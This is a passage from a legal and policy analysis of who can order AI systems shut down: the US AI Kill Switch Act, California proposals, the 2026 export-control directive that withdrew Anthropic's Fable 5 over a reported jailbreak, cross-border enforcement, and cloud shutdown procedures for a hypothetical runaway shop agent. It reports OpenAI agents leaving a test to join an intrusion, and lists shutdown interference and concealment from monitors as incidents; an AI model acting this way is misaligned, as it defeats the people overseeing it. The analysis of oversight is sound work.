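No AI-specific law in the United States gives any authority the power to stop a running system. Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily show the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before wider release, but states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The September accord between the White House and several AI companies recommends audits and internal controls but does not mention halting systems. Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 after the government used export-control law.

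California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither law gives the recipient of a report any power to stop the model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The current version of the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's AI Transparency Act is the only US law among the seven that Perez covers. It requires a provider to revoke a license within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has altered the AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The licensee must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone else.

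Perez found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise in their own safety frameworks to delay or withhold models that are too dangerous, but none of the frameworks commits the company to building a way to stop a model already in use.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included an early attempt to make developers design for shutdown. They would have had to be able to shut down the training of a large model, the model itself and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to state in advance when they would use this ability, and to weigh the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

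The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would add a public power to a similar design duty. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It would cover a company only if

- the company runs an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices,
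- it offers that system to others through an interface or hosted service, and
- it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test could leave out new models. If "such technology" in the bill means a particular model, a model released in March would have no revenue from the year before, so the rules would not cover its developer until at least January. People know least about a model's dangers in those first months. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

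The department would have 90 days to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain four capabilities:

1. stop inference,
2. end users' access,
3. suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky, and
4. shut the system down.

When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

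Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order the company to respond in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Department of Homeland Security would check this through an audit, inspection or similar means. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

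The bill's sponsors describe the trigger more broadly than the bill does. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), refers to shutting down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill requires the Secretary to determine first that a covered incident has occurred, so a danger of harm is not enough. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. They also include some events that need not cause any damage: interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and any "loss-of-control scenario" in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. For example, an agent that raised its own spending limit without permission could qualify even if it had not spent any money.

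The intrusion that prompted the bill might not qualify. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The intrusion might also not qualify because OpenAI was not yet offering the unreleased model to anyone.

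In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### California, Britain and the question of federal limits

Newsom has moved closer to the kind of law he vetoed. His September 2026 executive order, published by the State of California, told officials to examine a required "kill switch" for frontier models (the most capable ones), with ongoing testing by an independent organization. The order gave no one the power to shut anything down. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends requiring companies to develop verified shutdown procedures for their models and giving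 the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The state's power would be a backup for cases where a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The deadline matters because the power depends on a company's refusal, and officials cannot ask a company to act on an incident they have not heard about. The recommendations need new legislation to take effect, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority".

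The state's Legislative Analyst's Office has also reviewed a proposed ballot initiative that would create a commission with power to issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm.

Congress could limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would in its original form bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, does not include shutdown orders, but a state that could not demand reports or audits would have less evidence to base an order on. A summary released on 19 November describes a version that would let states keep stricter rules, though the sponsors had not yet published matching bill text.

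Unlike all of these, the proposal for emergency powers over British data centers concerns the buildings where workloads run. An order to a data center could halt a workload even if nobody could identify its developer, but it could also halt unrelated work on the same machines. Perez lists the United Kingdom among the countries with no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### Executive power or prior court approval

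The main argument for giving the power to an executive agency is speed. An AI agent can act in seconds, and a company that earns money from it has reasons to delay a shutdown. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) quotes Lieu calling for the federal government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Aviation offers a precedent. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US government grounded the aircraft by emergency order without first asking a court.

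The objection is that officials make mistakes and can abuse their powers. A mistaken order against a widely used model would cut off every hospital and bank that depends on it, and a government could threaten an order to punish a company it disliked. After the June directive, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Under a bill that the company circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk.

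That requirement would be hard to meet, because the developer usually holds the best evidence. Perez notes that developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google design the tests, interpret the results and influence what outsiders can examine. Aviation regulators also rely on manufacturers, but airlines employ their own engineers and independent investigators examine accidents. AI does not yet have equivalent checks. Auditors may also depend on the companies. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. California's panel suggests that state officials might assign the auditors.

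Court approval can be quick. Under Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. A judge could decide on an urgent AI shutdown in the same way if the government had evidence to present. In the July intrusion, even the fastest procedure would not have helped while nobody knew whom to name in the order.

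The evidence an authority needs should depend on what it wants to halt. A simple model makes this clearer. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the halt. Halting is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose the shop agent might cause €1 million of damage today, and suspending the German firm's account would cost €50,000 in lost sales. A 5% chance that the danger is real is enough to justify ordering the suspension. If the developer could stop the agent only by shutting down its model for all its customers, at a cost of €20 million, the order would not be justified even if the damage were certain, because the shutdown would cost more than the damage.

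The numbers are invented, and in a real emergency nobody would know *p* or *H* well. Still, the model supports letting an agency suspend a single account quickly on modest evidence, and requiring much stronger evidence, and a judge's approval where time allows, before a full shutdown. It also supports the third capability in the AI Kill Switch Act, because a company that can suspend one account rarely needs to cut off every user.

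Under the Act, a company could seek review only after the order was issued. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The U.S. House of Representatives text does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first, but it sets no deadline for the court's decision. A company could therefore lose most of the customers affected by the order before winning its case.

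An expiry date would limit that damage without delaying the first halt. Perez proposes that each order include the reasons for it, specify who may certify that the system can restart, and expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that the order is necessary. The Act sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for lifting them.

One objection to short orders is that a real danger can outlast them. The US grounding of the 737 MAX lasted about 20 months, and an order that expired every 14 days would have needed more than 40 renewals. Officials and judges might start approving renewals routinely. A law could address this by making the first order very short and letting a court set a longer period once both sides have presented evidence. The agency could still act quickly, but it would have to justify a long shutdown to the court.

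All of these procedures need a clear trigger. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of the California and federal proposals and recommends testing the procedure beforehand. A trigger such as "ten payments above the approved limit within an hour" is easy to test but misses dangers nobody foresaw. "Loss of control" covers more dangers, but two officials could read the same log and disagree about whether it had happened. A law could use measurable triggers for quick suspensions and keep the broad wording for orders that a court reviews promptly.

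### Whom an authority could order to stop the shop agent

Suppose the shop agent, without the job-screening feature, starts ordering and paying for far too much stock. The table shows whom an authority could order to act under the EU AI Act, and under H.R. 9917 if Congress passed it and the developer were large enough to be covered.

| Site | Who controls it | EU AI Act | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|
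| The large model | US developer | The Commission could have it withdrawn from the EU market | Yes, including for the German firm's account alone |
| Interfaces to tools | German firm | No | No |
| The program's server | Host in Ireland | No | No |
| The model's servers | US developer and its cloud company | Only through an order about the model | Only through an order to the developer |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | No | No |
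| Power supply | Utility or data center | No | No |
| Shop devices | German firm and the shops | No | No |

The Commission's power is poorly suited to this case because it applies to general-purpose models, and using it would withdraw the model from every customer in the EU over a fault in one firm's ordering program. A national authority would have trouble using article 79, because surplus stock is an economic loss and the article covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The German firm would have no duty under article 26(5) to suspend its agent, because the agent is not high-risk.

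H.R. 9917 would let the US government order the narrower measure of suspending the firm's account, but only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Surplus stock worth €1 million is far below the bill's $100 million damage threshold, so the Secretary would have to classify the over-ordering as a loss of control. Even then, the order would not reach the purchases already prepared in Ireland or the small models in the shops.

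Under these two laws, nobody could order the Irish host to switch off the program's server or the German firm to revoke the bank credential, the two steps that would stop the payments most directly. The firm could take both steps voluntarily, and the host's contract might let it suspend a customer that causes harm. Otherwise, an injured supplier or a public authority would have to ask an ordinary court for an injunction under general law. The judge would need evidence of the harm, a legal claim against the firm or its host, and jurisdiction over whichever of them the order named.

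## Enforcing a shutdown order across borders

When a workload runs in several countries, several states can usually claim jurisdiction, or legal authority. A state can regulate companies based in its territory, including what they do abroad, so the United States could order the developer of the shop agent's large model to stop running it in Singapore as well as in Virginia. A state can also regulate machines in its territory, so Germany could order the data center in Frankfurt to switch off the American developer's servers.

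The EU AI Act covers a provider anywhere in the world if it puts its system on the EU market or if people use the system's output in the EU. US export law can still apply to technology after it leaves the country, including an American AI chip owned by a Singaporean company in Singapore.

All of these grounds let a state make a rule, but enforcing the rule abroad is much harder. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it. German police cannot enter a data center in Virginia and switch off a server, even if German law clearly forbids what the server is doing. Germany has to find someone within its reach who can stop the server, or ask American authorities for help.

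A country can often enforce an order against a foreign company that does business there. In August 2024 the social network X closed its office in Brazil while defying a Supreme Court judge's orders to block certain accounts. The judge had internet providers block X nationwide. To collect X's fines, he also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company with the same controlling owner. X complied without the judge having to act against any server in the United States, and he lifted the block in October.

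### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government caused a worldwide shutdown of two AI models by using its authority over an American company and its control of exported technology.

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday, 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks, because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

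On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report on a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat.

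A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a license to export either model to any destination or transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

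The letter also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian working in Chicago, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore withdrew both models from everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models kept running.

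Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed it to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organizations listed in an annex to a second letter, including their foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still arranging with the government to give more domestic and foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

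Commerce had not publicly stated what would end the suspension. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what his criteria were and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

The conditions came out of negotiations instead. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised the government early access to future models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

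### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and the company's. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter also cited officials' fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

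Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents.

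The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. Most of that evidence comes from the company or people it consulted, but, as Perez notes, the government disclosed no specific finding to counter it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

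### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

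Lutnick relied on two provisions that concern exports and similar transfers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. But when someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a prompt and gets an answer, the model weights stay on the developer's servers, so it is unclear whether the developer has exported anything.

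The US Commerce Department's past practice suggests that letting someone abroad use an AI model remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. Under a separate rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this rule does not cover remote use either, because it requires a "release" that reveals the technology, and a user who reads a model's answers never sees its weights or code.

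Congress also seems to have thought that Commerce lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of July, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports.

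In the government's favor, Loveless writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Commerce could also point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone access to the model starts to look like transferring it. Harvard Law Review replies that the rules already exempt a comparable case. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can recover the source code from it with a lot of work.

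Rozenshtein suggests treating a model's answers as the export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could cover instructions for building a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking particular kinds of answer better than blocking a whole model, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law. But a control on weights alone would affect only foreign employees who work with them, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

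Under the existing rules, the case against the directive is stronger, but no court has decided it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce's November rule on remote access does not settle the question, because it concerns chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that works mainly through the sale of chips to data centers.

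The government can therefore try the same method again, and a company would probably obey before suing. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of a model. The threat alone may be enough to make them comply. In the same month as the directive, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

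### Whether the directive was aimed at Europe

Within hours of the withdrawal, politicians across Europe were calling it an American kill switch. The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He reads the reported facts as suggesting that officials wanted the models offline for everyone. They first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, which would have cut off Americans as well.

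Christakis argues that officials then singled out foreigners because the strongest tool immediately available was export control, which distinguishes foreigners from Americans. He finds no alternative as quick or clear. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software the way regulators recall a medicine.

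This is a convincing account of the original order, although Christakis himself calls nationality a poor test of danger. The order kept a French hospital's security team from using Fable 5 but did not target American criminals. His argument is weaker for the restoration, because Anthropic restored Mythos 5 access for a set of US organizations on 26 June while comparable defenders in Europe had to wait. That may reflect how quickly the government could vet each group, but for a few days American organizations had a defensive tool that allied ones did not.

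Christakis does not deny that Europe is dependent. One government cut off worldwide access to a leading model in an afternoon, including for foreign customers it may not have meant to target.

### Cutoffs through sanctions

Sanctions can also stop a hosted service by making it illegal for companies to deal with a named person or organization. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. News outlets then reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email.

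Who disconnected Khan is disputed. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) quotes Microsoft's statement that it never ceased or suspended services to the ICC. The company later told the British Parliament that the court itself had made the decision. According to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), Microsoft corrected that testimony as inaccurate after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. If those reports are right, Microsoft could truthfully say that it had not suspended the court's service, even though it had forced the court to disconnect Khan.

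A cutoff may not require a final order. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. Chavez recounts that the next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its license and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalized its measure. MBaer was already in serious trouble with its own regulator, so the American threat was not the only cause of its closure, but the timing suggests that the threat led the bank to drop its appeal.

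European sanctions can have the same effect. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and office software. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had ordered the suspension. The EU's rules forbid making "economic resources" available to a sanctioned company, and under its guidance these can include services. Microsoft restored the services shortly before a hearing in the Delhi High Court. When a company's staff and systems span several countries, suspending a customer everywhere may be the safest way to comply with one country's law, even if that law does not apply where the customer is.

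### The CLOUD Act compels data, not shutdown

European politicians often mention the US CLOUD Act of 2018 together with the kill switch. The Act settled a dispute over whether an American warrant could compel Microsoft to hand over emails it stored in Dublin. Providers under US jurisdiction must now produce data they possess or control, wherever they store it. The Act lets the government obtain data but doesn't empower it to order a shutdown.

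If American prosecutors served such an order on the US developer, it might have to hand over the shop agent's request logs from Frankfurt, and the model there would keep running. Investigators could use those logs to help find the workload, but they would need another legal power to stop it. Chavez distinguishes these two powers as the "long arm" that reaches data and the "kill switch" that cuts off service through sanctions or export controls.

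If the German firm encrypts its stored data and keeps the key, its cloud provider can hand over only scrambled files. But encryption does not protect the firm if the provider has to close the firm's account.

### Sovereign clouds as a defense against foreign shutdown

European governments and companies are trying to reduce this exposure with "sovereign clouds", which keep a cloud service's machines, staff or ownership under local control. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would sort services into four levels. The lowest requires infrastructure in the EU, and the highest requires control of the whole supply chain without foreign interference. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive workloads. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical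 systems.

American providers have responded with their own products. AWS runs a European Sovereign Cloud with separate infrastructure and staff who live in the EU, and designed it to keep operating if it is cut off from the rest of the world. Microsoft has promised to challenge orders to suspend its European operations, and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop. Google offers a cloud that customers can completely disconnect from outside networks.

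These measures can delay a cutoff and give customers time to move, but Chavez points out that an American provider must obey a sanctions order whatever its contracts say. A European-owned cloud avoids that problem, but it may still run American chips and software, and if an American developer withdraws a model, customers lose it wherever their own servers are. If the German firm moved its agent program from Ireland to a German-owned cloud, it would still depend on the US developer for the large model. If the developer withdrew that model, only models whose weights the firm holds, such as the small one in the shops, would keep working.

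Measures that protect a firm from arbitrary foreign shutdown orders also protect it from justified ones. If a firm abroad runs its own copy of a model in a local cloud and its agent starts attacking American companies, the US government can no longer stop the agent by ordering an American provider to act. It would have to persuade the government of the country where the servers are, which would have more control than before.

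### Court rulings on worldwide removal orders

Courts have not yet settled whether one country can order an AI service to stop worldwide. The nearest precedents concern search results and social media posts.

The broadest order came from Canada, in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company, had sued a former distributor for selling copies of its product online. The distributor ignored the court's orders and kept trading from an unknown location. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google, which was not accused of wrongdoing, remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. The judges reasoned that most of the sales were outside Canada, so removing the websites only from Canadian results would not have prevented the harm.

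A judge could use similar reasoning to order a cloud host or model developer to stop serving a harmful customer. The comparison is weaker for a complete shutdown, because removing a few websites barely burdened Google, whereas stopping a model would cut off every customer who had done nothing wrong.

*Equustek* also shows the limits of enforcing an order abroad. After Google sued, a federal court in California held the Canadian order unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with an American law protecting internet companies. A Canadian court then refused to lift the order because no American law prohibited Google from obeying it. Canada could still penalize Google in Canada but could not expect American courts to help enforce the order.

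In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), France's data protection authority wanted Google to apply the "right to be forgotten" to every version of its search engine. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires Google to remove results only from its versions for EU countries. Google must also take measures that at least seriously discourage people in the EU from finding those results on its other versions. The court added that EU law does not prohibit a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

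Limiting an order to one territory makes less sense for AI agents than for search results. Search results cause harm in a country mostly when people there read them, but an agent can cause harm there from abroad. If a developer blocked German users from its model, an agent in Singapore could still use the model to attack a German bank.

Nine days later the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*. An Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a defamatory post. The court held that EU law on internet hosts allows a national judge to order worldwide removal, subject to international law. The order may cover identical posts and equivalent ones, provided that the host does not have to assess each post's meaning for itself.

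That last condition would be a problem for an AI shutdown because file matching finds only exact copies of a program. A judge would have to describe the target by features the host can check, such as the customer's account or the credentials the program uses.

An Australian court was the most reluctant to order a worldwide block. In April 2024, after an attacker stabbed a bishop during a service in Sydney, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove videos of the attack. X blocked them in Australia, but people there could still watch them by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be elsewhere. The Commissioner wanted X to hide the videos from everyone, but the Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order requiring this. Justice Kennett held that the law required only "reasonable" steps, and that deciding what people in other countries could see went beyond them.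 He also thought an American court would be unlikely to enforce such an order. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

The same objection would apply to a German order to switch off a model for users in Brazil or Japan. It would be weaker if the order covered only the German firm's own account, even though the developer would have to suspend that account in Virginia and Singapore too. An authority acting abroad is therefore more likely to succeed if its order has a narrower target.

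### Conflicting orders and slow assistance

A company that operates in two countries may face one order to stop a service and another to continue it. Some states try to create this conflict with blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign rules. The EU's 1996 blocking statute prohibits European companies from complying with listed American sanctions, chiefly those on Cuba and Iran.

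In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the EU blocking statute, which prohibits EU companies from complying with certain US sanctions, to a communications service. Telekom Deutschland had ended the phone and internet contracts of the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The court held that the prohibition applied even though no American authority had ordered the company to act. But it told the German judges to consider whether keeping the contracts would expose Telekom to disproportionate losses, since about half of its parent group's revenue came from the United States. A blocking statute may therefore give a customer a legal argument for keeping a service, but it doesn't guarantee that the service will continue.

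The EU statute would have been little use against the Anthropic directive. It lists particular American laws, and the export law that Lutnick used was not among them when the EU last expanded the list in 2018. Even if that law had been listed, a European court could not have made an American company in California switch the model back on.

When a state cannot reach anyone who controls the workload, it has to ask another government. In criminal cases, prosecutors use mutual legal assistance, a treaty procedure for getting evidence from abroad. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime provides a faster channel through 24-hour contact points that can have data preserved quickly. However, both procedures exist mainly to collect evidence, so even a fast reply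 may provide a copy of the agent's logs but leave the agent running. Police forces that dismantle botnets (networks of hijacked computers) avoid this problem by agreeing in advance to act at the same time.

Cooperation works better within the EU. A German market surveillance authority, which checks whether products are safe and lawful, can ask its Irish counterpart to take enforcement measures under a 2019 regulation that also covers AI systems. The Irish authority must act without delay unless it has specific grounds to refuse. Irish courts must also enforce a German civil injunction without first holding separate proceedings to recognize it. If the German judge granted the injunction without hearing the defendant, it must be served on the defendant before enforcement, so the defendant is warned. Because the court route covers civil and commercial disputes, an injured supplier could use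 it more easily than a regulator exercising public powers.

### Stopping the shop agent from Germany

Suppose the shop agent is sending fraudulent invoices across Europe, and a German authority has obtained a valid order under German law to stop the whole service.

| Part of the service | What Germany can do directly | Through a company's local presence | Only with foreign help |
|---|---|---|---|
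| Credentials and accounts | Order the German firm to revoke or close them | Press banks and suppliers with German branches to block them | Compel companies that have no German business |
| Agent program in Ireland | Order the German firm to stop it | Press the host's German subsidiary, if it has one | Make the host switch off the server |
| Large model in Frankfurt | Order the data center to switch off the servers | Press the developer's German office | None needed |
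| Large model in Virginia and Singapore | Nothing | Press the developer to suspend the firm's account | Switch off the servers by force |
| Devices in German shops | Order the firm or shops to stop them, or seize them | None needed | None needed |
| Devices in other countries | Order the German firm to send a stop command | Press shop chains that also trade in Germany | Seize or unplug the devices |

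The German firm is the best place to start because Germany has full authority over it and its staff can act abroad without involving foreign officials. From an office in Germany, they can revoke the bank and email credentials, end the program in Ireland, close the account with the US developer and send a stop command to every connected device. A German civil court can enforce an injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per violation or with detention. The main limitation is that the stop command can't reach devices that are offline.

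If the firm refuses, or an intruder has locked its staff out of their accounts, the authority has to work through the other companies. The US developer can do the most, because suspending one account cuts off the agent's access to the large model in all three regions. If the developer sells its service in Germany, the authority can threaten it with fines or a ban on sales there, where German or EU law allows it. If the developer has no staff, assets or customers in Germany, the authority depends on American officials, because US courts do not normally enforce other countries' fines or regulatory orders.

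The Irish host comes next, because the program may still be carrying out instructions the model has already issued. A German subsidiary of the host may be able to pass on an order, but its staff may have no technical access to servers in Ireland. The authority should therefore contact its Irish counterpart at the same time as the subsidiary.

Switching off the large model's servers in Frankfurt would achieve the least, although they are the only part of the model that German officials can physically reach. The other two regions would take over the agent's requests, while unrelated customers in Frankfurt might lose their service.

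## Halting a service inside the cloud

Suppose the German firm decides to stop the shop agent, and the host in Ireland and the US developer agree to help. They can still fail, because cloud software restarts programs that stop. The three companies need to act in an order that keeps each stopped part from restarting.

| Step | What the companies do | What can happen if they skip it |
|---|---|---|
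| 1. Freeze changes | Block new deployments and automatic scaling | Software adds copies during the shutdown |
| 2. Disable recovery | Turn off failover and scheduled restarts | A standby server or a nightly job starts the agent again |
| 3. Stop new requests | Refuse messages from the shops and freeze the task queue | The agent keeps taking on work |
| 4. Revoke credentials | Cancel access to the bank, email and suppliers, and block new access | A copy that nobody found keeps paying suppliers |
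| 5. End the programs | Let running tasks finish, or kill them | The program carries out instructions it already has |
| 6. Save evidence | Copy logs, memory and settings | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did |
| 7. Confirm | Look for activity in independent records | A surviving copy keeps working |

If money is leaving the account, the firm should revoke the bank credential before doing anything else. An agent that places 40 orders a minute can place 200 during a five-minute freeze. The firm should also start saving evidence before step 5, because killing a program erases its memory.

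Revoking every credential at once can cause damage, because an agent in the middle of a sale still needs access to the sales records. The firm can first revoke the credentials that allow new actions, such as sending payments and emails, and keep those for sales records and logs until the running tasks finish. If the firm suspects an intruder, it should revoke all the credentials immediately and repair the records later.

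Freezing the task queue, which A-Team Insight also recommends, stops work that the program has accepted but not begun. In step 3 the program should send the shop devices an explicit refusal, so they do not start their own small models.

### Why killed programs come back

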